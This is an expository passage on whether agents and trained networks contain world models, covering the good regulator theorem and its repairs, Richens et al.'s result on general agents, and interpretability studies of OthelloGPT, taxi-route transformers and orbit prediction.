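H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same system state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

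To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. It could lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is more common overall. For example, if the two outcomes occur 60% and 40% of the time, changing this to 70% and 30% lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator already achieves the lowest possible entropy, so all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can then drop all but one of them without changing the entropy.

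Conant and Ashby called h a model of the system, and concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. They acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, because they vary their responses for no benefit. They called these regulators "unnecessarily complex". The theorem therefore doesn't cover every good regulator, despite the paper's title.

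Critics object more to what counts as a model. Suppose the robot has to stay at the post in cell 5 while draughts push it left, push it right or die away. If driving right holds it against the wall in all three cases, it can drive right constantly without the outcome varying. The function h then gives the same response to every draught. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that such a constant policy satisfies the theorem, but they don't accept it as meaningful evidence of a model. The policy is a model only in the sense that Ashby's one-state machine is a simplified version of every machine.

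Even when h varies with the state, it is a policy, not a transition function. Low entropy is also different from success, since a robot that always gets stranded in cell 3 has zero outcome entropy. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial, and *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that people still debate whether the original paper shows what its title claims.

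### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, adds that the original proof gives the regulator the system's state directly, so a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model. He first changes the setup so that the regulator sees only some data X and its goal is high expected utility instead of low entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each state from the data and responded only to those probabilities, though it may not actually calculate them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original result to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

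To show that the regulator must really hold these probabilities, Wentworth splits its information into two parts. The regulator first sees X and stores a summary M. It then sees Y, which determines the task, and has to act using only M and Y. He proves that M must be equivalent to the list of probabilities P(S | X) if three further conditions hold:

- The regulator always makes the best decision.
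- It stores as little information as it can.
- The tasks are varied enough that, for any two different lists of probabilities, at least one task requires different decisions.

For example, suppose the robot has worked out from its sensor readings that it is in cell 3 with probability 0.8 and in cell 4 with probability 0.2. It must erase the readings and then choose between a guaranteed amount of charge, y, and a gamble that gives it one unit of charge if it is in cell 4. It should take the gamble when y is 0.1 and refuse when y is 0.3. To choose correctly for any y between 0 and 1, the robot has to store the probability 0.2. If y is always 0.5, it only has to remember that cell 4 is less likely than cell 3.

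The range of tasks thus determines how detailed the summary must be. The limit on storage is also necessary, because without it the robot could keep all its readings and work out each answer when asked. Even with both conditions, M might describe only where the robot is now. M must contain information about how the corridor responds to commands only if the unknown state S includes facts such as the success rate of a move.

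### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues weaken the requirement on the regulator and change what counts as a model. They consider an agent and an environment that both change by fixed rules, one step at a time. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of the pair. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of combined states that the pair never leaves once inside.

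One of their examples is a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. To add some numbers, suppose the room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 24 °C and on at 20 °C. Once the system is running normally, the heater is on only when the room is at 20 to 23 °C, and off only when it is at 21 to 24 °C. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24 °C. These beliefs are always true, and they change at the right moments in response to the sensor readings.

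Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator in this way. The result also covers an organism that regulates its own body temperature, though the beliefs are still about the environment. But the model may be trivial. If a room stays between 19 and 25 °C by itself, a device with one internal state counts as a good regulator, and its single belief is that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues use this possibility to explain the apparent counterexamples from artificial life.

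This makes the theorem compatible with Brooks's robots. It also makes the model depend on an observer, as it does for Minsky, because the beliefs depend on which good set and which group of states the observer picks. Virgo and colleagues accept this and describe the model as part of a stance that an observer may take. They add that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. The theorem doesn't show that the thermostat itself uses anything as a model.

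### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more specific result, the internal model principle. It applies to a controller that has to bring an error to zero despite a lasting disturbance, and keep doing so when the properties of the controlled system change slightly. They showed that, for linear systems, such a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

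Suppose a car on cruise control needs six extra units of throttle to hold its speed on a long, even hill. If the controller adds two units for each km/h of lost speed, the car settles 3 km/h below the set speed. If it adds six units for each km/h, the car settles 1 km/h below. A controller of this kind can never hold the set speed on the hill, because at that speed it would add no extra throttle and the car would slow down again.

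Engineers solve this by also adding up the error over time. The running total grows until it supplies all six units by itself. It then keeps its value while the error is zero, just as the hill keeps its slope, and in this sense it is a model of the hill. An engineer could instead set six extra units in advance, but the error would return as soon as the car carried a heavier load.

If the road rises and falls in a regular 30-second cycle, a running total isn't enough. The controller needs an oscillator with the same period, like one crank in the tide predictor. Once the error has disappeared, the oscillator keeps running and varies the throttle without further correction.

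Sensing alone therefore can't replace an internal model in these cases, contrary to Brooks's claim. But the model may be very small, and the controller needs it only to remove the error completely. If a driver accepts losing 1 km/h, the controller can work without a model. The principle is also hard to extend. Virgo and colleagues note that one recent version requires the controller to observe the controlled system fully, which few animals or robots can do.

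### What an agent's choices reveal

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* concerns a full transition function. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its transition probabilities don't change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state, and chooses without randomness. The corridor meets these conditions if the robot can read its cell number.

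The agent's policy takes a goal as input. A basic goal specifies some states or actions and requires one of them now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n basic goals, where n is called its depth. Goals can also include alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

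The agent can be suboptimal, but its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − d times the best possible chance, where d is the failure rate. If d = 0.1 and the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

Richens and colleagues recover the transition function by asking the agent to choose between bets. To find out how often a move right from cell 3 succeeds, we give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press "left" first and then succeed in more than k of five attempts to move right from cell 3, or press "right" first and then succeed in at most k of them. The robot can take as long as it likes to return to cell 3 between attempts. Its first press commits it to one alternative, so we only need to see that press for each value of k.

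| k | Chance of more than k successes | Chance of at most k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.058 | left |
| 3 | 0.737 | 0.263 | left |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.672 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | right |

The best first move changes at k = 4, which gives an estimated success rate of 4 out of 5, or 0.8. This is exactly right, but an optimal robot would also switch at k = 4 for any success rate between about 0.69 and 0.87, a range that narrows with more attempts.

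An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only by a limited amount. Let k* be the number of successes, out of N attempts, at which it switches to preferring "at most k*". The chance of at most k* successes must then be at least 1 − d times the chance of more than k*. Since the two chances add up to 1, the chance of at most k* successes is at least (1 − d)/(2 − d). The same argument at k* − 1 gives the same minimum for the chance of at least k* successes. With d = 0.1, this minimum is 0.47, so k* must be close to the middle of the distribution.

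A form of Chebyshev's inequality then limits how far k* can be from the average number of successes, NP. The chance that a random number lies t or more standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit applies below the average. Since the chance is at least (1 − d)/(2 − d), t² can be at most 1/(1 − d). The standard deviation of the number of successes is √(NP(1 − P)), so k* is within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − d)) of NP. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the first move adds one, so N = (n − 1)/2. Dividing by N gives the error bound:

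|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For a transition probability P = 0.8 and a failure rate d = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 at depth 11, which allows five attempts, and 0.06 at depth 101, which allows 50. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have to handle goals of depth 901 for the same bound of 0.06. So even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information about the transition function if its failure rate stays below 1 on very long goals.

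The guarantee is weaker for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, an agent with d = 0.1 at depth 101 could be off by 0.015, so it might treat the event as impossible. Leaving out a rare event can be a serious mistake, as it was for the robot that occasionally tipped over.

### Immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the next step. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 and has to be in cell 4 after one move. It should press "right" whether that works 80% of the time or 10%, provided that "left" is no better. Its choice shows only that "right" is at least as likely to work as "left". The same policy would be optimal even in a corridor where both commands had the same effect. An observer who knew the robot's choice for every immediate goal therefore couldn't rule out any value for any single transition probability.

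Brooks's approach suits tasks in which an agent only has to pick the best next step, because a ranking of its actions is enough for that. The agent needs the probabilities when it has to compare long courses of action, as in the theorem's tasks.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors were as follows.

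| Steps of experience | Queries up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The theorem's bound guaranteed nothing about these agents because they failed completely at some goals. The procedure still worked fairly well on average, which suggests that meeting the strict requirement on every goal may matter less in practice.

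Deeper queries hardly helped with the agents that had only 500 steps of experience, because the procedure can't recover knowledge that an agent lacks. With 10,000 steps, each of the 100 pairs of state and action came up about 100 times. A probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.04, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents rather than the procedure.

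Each agent in this experiment was built to learn a model, in the form of a transition table, and plan with it. The recovery procedure had access only to the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a model in an agent known to have one, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

### Random choices, hidden states and fewer goals

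Cifuentes removed two of the assumptions and weakened a third. The first extension covers agents that choose at random. Such an agent's failure rate must be below one half, because flipping a coin between two alternatives always gives at least half the best possible chance of success, without any knowledge of the environment. The error bound is also looser. For P = 0.8 and d = 0.1, it rises from 0.19 to a nearly useless 0.54 with five attempts, and from 0.06 to 0.10 with 50.

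The second extension covers agents that can't see the full state. Surprisingly, the bound is the same as for randomising agents, even if the robot's sensor gives the same reading in every cell. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true cells. With no time limit, the robot can wander at random and will eventually have made all the required attempts to move right from cell 3. It only has to choose the better bet at the start, and it needs the success rate to do that. It may then achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has.

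The result would fail if the goals referred to sensor readings instead, because a robot whose sensor always gave the same reading could be optimal without knowing anything about the corridor. Cifuentes does not say which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases, and warns that the result might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking a long time.

The third extension needs far fewer goals, each with only two alternatives, succeeding r times in a row or failing s times in a row. In the corridor, the probability is 0.210 for seven successes in a row, 0.168 for eight, and 0.2 for a single failure. An optimal robot therefore prefers seven successes to one failure, but one failure to eight successes. These two choices show that the success rate is between 0.797 and 0.812. In general, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original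 bound.

An imperfect agent has to handle goals about three times as deep for this to work, and the proof again assumes a failure rate below one half. The agent must also choose well between very unlikely alternatives. For example, a run of 50 successes, each with probability 0.8, happens about once in 70,000 tries, so nobody could confirm that the agent chooses well by counting how often it succeeds.

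### Changed environments

In all of these results, the goals vary while the environment stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024) let the environment change, and showed that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents which variables affect which others.

According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Suppose a robot works in a corridor with a warning lamp that is usually on when the floor is slippery. Either the wet floor switches on the lamp, or the lamp's heat melts frost and wets the floor. If both changes happen within a single step, the same transition table can describe both cases, and the robot can use it to plan for any goal. But if someone unplugs the lamp, the floor stays slippery in the first case and dries in the second.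 To adapt without trying the floor again, the robot has to know which case is true.

A transition function contains some causal information, because it gives the effects of the agent's own actions. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to pursue varied goals in a fixed environment.

### From the policy to a model in use

The theorem shows that an observer can work out the transition function from the agent's policy. Saying that the agent has a model and uses it is a further claim. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the information is in the policy. They don't claim that the agent uses it to plan, or make any deeper claim about what the agent knows.

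In the corridor example, a robot could contain the information in the transition table without using it to make predictions. To estimate the success rates for all ten pairs of cell and command from 50 attempts each, we need the robot's first move in about 500 bets. An engineer could calculate the best first moves in advance and store them as a list. The robot would look up its first move, then follow a simple rule for walking back to the right cell and trying again. Its choices would reveal the transition table to within a few hundredths, because the list contains that information. But the robot would not step from one predicted cell to the next, and the list would be useless for a goal that wasn't on it.

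A robot that has to handle every goal could not store a list with a separate answer for each. The corridor has ten pairs of cell and command, so there are 1,024 possible sets of pairs and, with three choices of timing, 3,072 basic goals. These make about 9.4 million sequences of depth two, and a goal can include any selection of those sequences as alternatives. The robot would have to calculate its answers from something much more compact, and a transition table is an obvious candidate.

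This is a good reason to expect a model in a very general agent, but it depends on limited memory, which the theorem doesn't include. Wentworth's result does include a memory limit, but that limit applies to what the agent remembers about the state. Neither result shows that the compact structure is a table the agent runs forward. To establish that, researchers would have to change the structure inside the agent and see whether its choices change accordingly.

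An agent may also have an accurate model but plan so badly with it that its failure rate is too high for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant for agents whose beliefs are wrong. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model instead of the true transition function. But this version assumes that the agent has a model.

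Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Designers still don't have to build a model in, because an agent trained only to choose good actions could meet the theorem's conditions. Its policy would then contain the information in a model, even if no one intended it.

The conclusion conflicts with Brooks's claim only for agents that have to commit before they act. In the bets, the robot's first move settles which alternative it is pursuing, so it can't try a few moves to see how often they succeed. If it could make twenty trial moves first, it could choose well without already having stored the success rate, although it would need to count the results. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent that can't feasibly learn an accurate model in advance will have to learn some of what it needs by interacting with the environment.

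## How to test whether a trained network contains a model

An engineer can find the corridor's transition table in the robot's memory, but what a trained network has learned is spread over millions of numbers called weights. Each input also produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find out whether a network contains a model, researchers try to read the state of the world from its activations, change the activations and see how the output changes, or study the output alone. Recovering a transition function from an agent's bets uses only the output, but it requires an agent that pursues long goals on request, and most of the networks below only continue a sequence.

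### A network trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, and the network learned to predict the next symbol. The training data included neither the rules nor any sign that the symbols stood for squares. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

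The network had not simply memorised games. The researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board with a probe

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a property of the world from a network's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only compare weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. The best probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

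In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes that predicted whether a disc was black or white. The two descriptions contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is. But the player about to move is black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe for colour can't reverse its answer every turn.

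A probe's failure is weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

A probe can also succeed when the network contains no model of the board. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from the moves. Similarly, suppose the robot's memory holds only its starting cell and a log of its successful moves. A probe that can add and subtract could calculate the robot's current cell from the log, even though the robot never does this calculation.

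John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials. They proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which the labels are random. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

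selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task

If a probe predicts the robot's cell with 97% accuracy and learns random labels with 95% accuracy, its selectivity is only two percentage points, so the 97% may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than more powerful probes of similar accuracy.

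The Othello studies used a different check. When Li and colleagues trained their more powerful probe on an untrained network, it got about 26% of squares wrong. The same probe, given the same moves, therefore couldn't work out the board without the trained network. A linear probe is even less able to compute the board on its own. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) proposes a framework for studying how changes to the process behind the training data would affect what the network represents.

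### Changing the board inside the network

Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so Li and colleagues tested whether the Othello network used its internal board by changing it. They picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified the disc as black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error.

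Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors after the edit. The unedited network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered boards. The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the network averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The second result is stronger evidence because no game in the training data could have led to those boards.

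Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit. They turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at every layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average. They could also erase a disc, which gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

Both teams edited several layers. A transformer's layers process the activations one after another, and a later layer may restore what an experimenter has changed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which several layers build up the board while others already read from it. Editing one layer has some effect, but editing several works better. So a failed edit at one layer doesn't show that the network ignores the information.

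### What an editing test takes for granted

An edit is informative only if it changes what the experimenter meant to change. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a trade-off in which a more powerful edit may change the intended property more thoroughly but also damage other information. If the network then behaves differently, the damage could be the reason. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore measures both an edit's completeness and its selectivity, meaning how far it leaves other properties alone.

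A deeper problem is that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between activations and the things they are supposed to stand for can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their result is a stronger version of Putnam's argument about the rock, because the match still holds when the activations are edited. Most researchers prevent such matches by using only linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues point out that the theory behind editing tests doesn't justify this restriction. The restriction rests on a separate assumption about how networks store information. If that assumption is right, adding a fixed vector to the activations, as Nanda and colleagues did, gives better evidence than edits that follow a nonlinear probe.

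Editing tests can also become circular. Suppose an experimenter thinks that a certain direction in the activations stands for square E6, but pushing the activations along it produces moves that don't fit the altered board. The experimenter could say that the push must have disturbed something else, so it wasn't a change to E6. If the experimenter uses the network's response to decide which pushes count as changes to E6, the hypothesis can never fail. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves more generally that if we use a causal model's own definition of an intervention to decide which actions are interventions, every causal model that fits the passive observations passes the test.

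The Othello experiments largely avoid this circularity. The researchers trained their probes on boards, not on legal moves, so the direction of each edit did not depend on the moves later used to test it. They did choose the number of layers to edit partly by what worked best. That could have improved the scores, but it is hard to see how it could have produced nearly all the right moves on a thousand impossible boards. The experiments do assume that squares are the right units to look for.

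### Local rules for working out the board

The probes and edits show that the network computes a board and uses it, but they don't show how. An interim report from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence that the network combines many rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule is roughly "if someone has played on A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, the discs on B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error.

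The same report examined how the network works out the legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the eight layers, individual units detected 75.2% of these patterns with high accuracy. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

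Readers of the report replied that a fast parallel algorithm might look like this set of local rules. Working out the board one move at a time can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to do many things at once. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves would look like a long series of local checks to someone who saw only the processor running it. The local rules are therefore compatible with a model of the board. But they make errors more likely in rare positions, where a rule that is usually right may have no other rule to correct it.

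The network may not always need the whole board, however. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often had every legal move right at an earlier layer than it had every square right. This may be because few squares are then empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler clues could be enough. But edits to the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board and simpler clues together.

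Later work has mostly kept the original interpretation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that updates a representation of the board and then uses it to predict moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board in similar ways.

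### Testing a network by its continuations

Probes and edits require access to a network's activations. Predicted sequences are easier to get, and the usual test counts how many of the predicted next moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this test is misleading. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

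Vafa and colleagues propose an alternative test, called compression, that compares whole continuations. Suppose the robot starts in cell 1 of the corridor, moves always succeed, and a move into a wall is illegal. "Right" and "right, right, left" both lead to cell 2. The same sequences of moves are legal after either history, so a network with the right model should accept the same continuations after both.

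The other test, distinction, uses histories that lead to different states. "Right" leads to cell 2 and "right, right" leads to cell 3. Both commands are legal from either cell, so a test of single moves can't show whether a network distinguishes the two cells. But "left, left" is legal from cell 3 and not from cell 2. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s guarantees that such a continuation exists for every pair of states if the description has no redundant states. To apply the tests to a network that outputs probabilities, Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every step a probability above 1%.

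### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". They trained one network on the shortest routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points, another on shortest routes with some random variation to imitate the effect of traffic, and a third on random walks.

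The networks did very well by ordinary measures. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced were legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. They did worse on the new tests. In the table, distinction precision is the share of real differences among those the network draws between two places, and distinction recall is the share of all real differences that the network draws.

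| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with variation | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network could tell places apart, but about half the time it treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different ones. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by this network's routes, they had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with errors added at the network's own error rate, was much closer to the real one.

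They then forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones. The table shows how often the network still completed a legal route.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest | Shortest, with variation | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

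When every detour was the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the random-walk network's figure at 75% fell to 51%. The other networks had learned from routes without wrong turns, so a single detour could take them somewhere unlike anything in their training.

Varied training data helped in Othello too. The network trained on random games passed both sequence tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, although the two had scored about equally on older tests. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. These were 2024 models, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones.

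### A faithful map that is hard to use

From these results, Vafa and colleagues concluded that the taxi networks were very far from recovering the street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk network and found that it contains a good map, though it sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on it.

For each intersection, researchers averaged the network's activations whenever the taxi was there, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. Using these directions, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. To change the taxi's position in the activations, they subtracted the direction for its real position and added the direction for another intersection one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then output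 the move that leads to the goal from the new position. It never output that move without an edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when the edit used random intersections.

The network has 4,516 of these directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of their variation lies in 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the signal for the true position is weak, an overlapping direction for the wrong intersection can become stronger, and the network picks a turn that would be legal at that wrong intersection. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal. Such states made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary routes but 5.4% of those in the test used to draw the map. Forced detours also create such states by pushing the taxi away from its goal.

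Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. With forced detours, the share of successful rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. So the explanation accounts for some of the failures, though many remained.

Their results count more against the compression test itself. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, and the network had the right position for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the goal farther away, which made the continuations longer, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, even though the network's position was still right in 99.8% of cases. A low score may therefore mean that the continuation was too hard, rather than that the network had confused two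 places.

This result applies only to the random-walk network. For the two networks trained on shortest routes, the same method could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and a probe for the streets found the correct next intersection 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. The networks' behaviour had correctly shown that something was wrong with all three, but it couldn't show that two lacked an accurate map while the third had one and used it unreliably.

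### Planetary orbits

A good model should also help with new questions about the same system. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, it predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses, but it was Newton who explained them by a force. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

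F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the network a little further on some examples of the true forces and had it predict the rest. Its predictions for our solar system were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In one sample of systems, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Four other samples each gave a different formula, none close to Newton's law. When the researchers used a comparison predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

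The comparison is slightly unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network can predict orbits very well without tracking the mass, but it needs the mass to calculate the force. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance, which can be calculated from the positions the network received.

Vafa and colleagues think the network learned separate rules of thumb for different cases. They also mention an earlier study in which a network did recover Newton's law of gravitation, after its designers built his laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) tries to explain why the force law failed to emerge by examining the assumptions built into a network's design.

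The 2025 study applied a related test to Othello. The researchers randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, then trained the network briefly on a few labelled games. A network that organises games by their boards should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should not consistently give matching labels to games that reach different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843, so training on Othello had not improved either score.

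The trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct board. One would expect this grouping from a network originally trained only to predict legal moves.

A network can contain information without relying on it when learning something new, so these results may not conflict with the probes, which could read nearly every square. Further training also changes the network, so a poor result may show only that the information was hard to reuse. For comparison, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions in the taxi network, although the network can still tell nearly all of them apart. This grouping makes the network more reliable, because if it mistakes one intersection for another, the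 turn it chooses is often still legal.

### The present state and how it changes

An experimenter who can read the present state with a probe has found the encoding h from the matching condition, but not the model's transition function T*. To find T*, the experimenter has to set the state, supply an action and see which state follows.

Beckmann and colleagues did this for the taxi network's streets. They added the direction for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew the most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. This is good evidence that the network encodes how positions change, though weaker than the evidence that it encodes the positions themselves.

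The Othello network represents changes to the board, but it doesn't step from one complete board to the next as the robot does with its table. As one reader of the 2024 report explained, a transformer can't feed the finished board from an earlier move back into the layers that compute the board after a later one. It has to work the board out again from the moves and from partly finished results. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs each move flips, and that editing this information changes its predictions.

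Large language models may not keep a complete state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied models that read about changes to the contents of several boxes. The models tended to gather the relevant facts and work out a box's contents when a question required it, instead of updating every box after every change. A probe for all the boxes halfway through the text could therefore find little, even if the model later answered correctly. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses two tests on language models trained to write plans. It probes for facts about the current state and checks whether the models' probabilities separate valid actions from invalid ones.

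For models that make long predictions, an edit should also have the right effect on later predictions. Suppose an experimenter changes the robot's imagined position from cell 2 to cell 4 and has the model predict the effect of three moves left. A probe may decode cell 4 right after the edit, but if the model then continues as if from cell 2, the edit changed only what the probe reads. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires a single edit to start the intended sequence of predictions, and compares it with random edits, edits towards the wrong target and no edit.

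Researchers have only begun to run such tests on models that predict images and video. *RolloutFaith* (2026) reviews the existing ones. One probes a model's activations for the variables of Atari games. WRBench checks whether predictions stay consistent when part of a scene leaves view and returns, and WorldSimProbe checks whether the predicted states show the commands being carried out. The Intervention Gap makes the same change in a real environment and an imagined one and compares the effects. According to *RolloutFaith*, none of these tests changes an internal representation once and follows the effect through the model's later predictions.

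## Whether having a model amounts to understanding

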